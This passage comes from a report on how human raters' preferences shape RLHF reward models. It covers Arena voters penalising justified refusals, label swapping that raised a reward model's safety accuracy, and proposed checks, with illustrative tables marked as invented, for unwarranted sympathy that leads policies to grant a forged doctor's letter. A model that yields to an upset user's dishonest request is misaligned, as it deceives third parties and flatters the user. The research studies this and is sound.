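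The strongest preference in Arena was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win after allowing for length. When Movva and colleagues read the clearest examples, they found that the refusals were usually justified and that the winning replies were often sexual or otherwise unsafe. HH-RLHF showed the opposite preference, with replies that went along with violent or illegal requests 14 percentage points less likely to win. If the student made her request in Arena, voters like these would probably reject a reply that declined it, whether or not they felt sorry for anyone.

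To repair the Arena data, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in up to 1,000 pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, an increase of about 37 percentage points that the researchers present as a 37% gain. Scores on other subjects, such as maths and following instructions, did not change detectably.

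The result is impressive for so few changes to two releases containing about 240,000 votes between them. But random guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model was exceptionally bad, and the repaired one still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues did not use the repaired reward model to train a chatbot, so we don't know how much the repair would improve one.

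The tool's features come from the replies alone, so it can't measure whether raters reward comfort more when the user is upset. To detect such sympathy, developers could first divide the prompts into distressed and calm ones, then estimate each feature's effect separately in each group.

One result from Community Alignment is relevant to comfort. A focus on emotions, empathy and wellbeing had almost no average effect on raters' choices, and raters differed less about it than about nearly any other feature. They differed about five times as much over paragraphs versus lists. This is some evidence against relying on recruitment, although most of the prompts were probably not from people in distress.

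Swapping labels also replaces raters' judgement with the developer's. This is easy to defend when the reply raters preferred is plainly harmful, but it would be much harder to defend if a developer swapped every pair in which they preferred a comforting reply, because many of those choices were right.

### The paired-prompt check

Developers could test raters with the same kind of paired prompts used in the direct audit of reward models. They would need a few hundred requests like the student's, each in an emotional and a neutral version. Both versions would come with the same two replies, equally warm and similar in length, one of which gives the user what they ask for.

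Software would randomly show each rater one version of a request. Nobody should see both, because they might guess the purpose and force themselves to be consistent. Some of the requests should be ones that a model ought to grant, such as help with an honest email asking for an extension. These are invented results:

| Request | Yielding reply chosen, neutral prompt | Yielding reply chosen, emotional prompt | Change | Change in reward gap |
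|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged doctor's letter | 30% | 42% | +12 points | +0.52 |
| Honest email asking for an extension | 80% | 88% | +8 points | +0.61 |

With 1,000 independent choices in each group, the margin of error on the 12-point change would be about 4 points. Choices about the same request are not fully independent, so the check needs many requests as well as many raters.

Only one of the two rows shows a bias to correct. The letter is false either way, so the 12 points are unwarranted sympathy. But raters who favour the email more strongly when they know about the bereavement are judging well. If a developer treated both changes as bias, the model would become less useful to grieving people. Outside assessors should decide for each request, before the check begins, whether the emotional details change the right answer.

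### Keeping warranted kindness

Developers could use the same check to compare ways of labelling, as long as they also measure what happens to kindness. For that, raters would choose between two honest replies to an upset user, one with condolences and one without. Suppose a developer tried three sets of instructions and got these results, which are also invented:

| Instructions to raters | Letter chosen, neutral prompt | Letter chosen, emotional prompt | Warm honest reply chosen over cold one |
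|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better reply | 30% | 42% | 75% |
| Answer the separate questions first | 25% | 28% | 74% |
| Ignore the user's feelings | 25% | 26% | 45% |

Telling raters to ignore feelings almost eliminates the effect of the distress, but a reward model trained on the resulting labels would slightly prefer the cold reply. A developer who looked only at the letter would miss this and choose those instructions. The separate questions leave a little more unwarranted sympathy but keep nearly all the kindness, which seems much better.

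A cold reply can also do harm. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues warned that a safe reply can be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and doesn't try again. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment with instructions, telling a model to put accuracy first made it neglect people's feelings far more often. Corrections to the reward model or to the reward during training carry the same risk if they penalise comfort along with agreement.

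### Following the labels into a finished model

A change in raters' choices matters only if it affects the reward model, and the paired prompts make it possible to test whether it does. Training one reward model on the emotional prompts with their labels and another on the neutral prompts with theirs would introduce a confound. The second model would never have seen an upset user during this training, so it might score responses to upset users differently just because the prompts were unfamiliar.

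A better design would put the emotional prompts in both training sets and vary only who labels the replies. One group of raters would read about the distress, and the other would judge the same replies without knowing about it. Any consistent difference between the resulting models would then be due to how the distress affected the raters.

Researchers would train a reward model on each set, starting from the same language model, and then train a policy against each reward model with the same settings. Both policies would answer new requests, including some unlike those in training, such as a tearful employee's request for a false reference. Graders who didn't know which policy wrote each reply would record whether the reply granted the request, whether it endorsed the user's account and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings.

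The invented figures for the letter show what to expect. The table uses the formula for the best policy, and assumes that the policy starts out equally likely to provide the letter or decline:

| Penalty λ | Letter provided, labels from raters who didn't see the distress | Letter provided, labels from raters who did | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 16% | 34% | 19 points |
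| 0.1 | 0.02% | 3.8% | 3.8 points |

With a moderate penalty, the policies differ by more percentage points than the labels do. With a weak penalty, they differ by fewer, because both groups of raters preferred the honest reply and training exaggerates that preference too. Even then, the odds of getting the letter would be about 190 times higher under the second policy. Researchers should therefore train with several penalty strengths and report odds as well as percentages, or they could mistake a large effect for a negligible one.

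If the policies behaved alike, the intermediate results would show where the effect disappeared. If the two groups of raters made the same choices, there was no sympathy to pass on. If their labels differed but the reward gaps didn't, the reward models failed to learn the difference. If the reward gaps also differed, the penalty or the starting model probably outweighed them. The experiment would need repeating with several base models, since a reward model inherits some preferences from its base model.

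The experiment could use small open models and would need about 10,000 labels, 5,000 from each group, which is less than a tenth of the number in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. At modest extra cost, a third group could label the emotional prompts using the separate questions. If the policy trained on this group's choices forged fewer letters and offered condolences just as often, developers would have a good reason to change the form.
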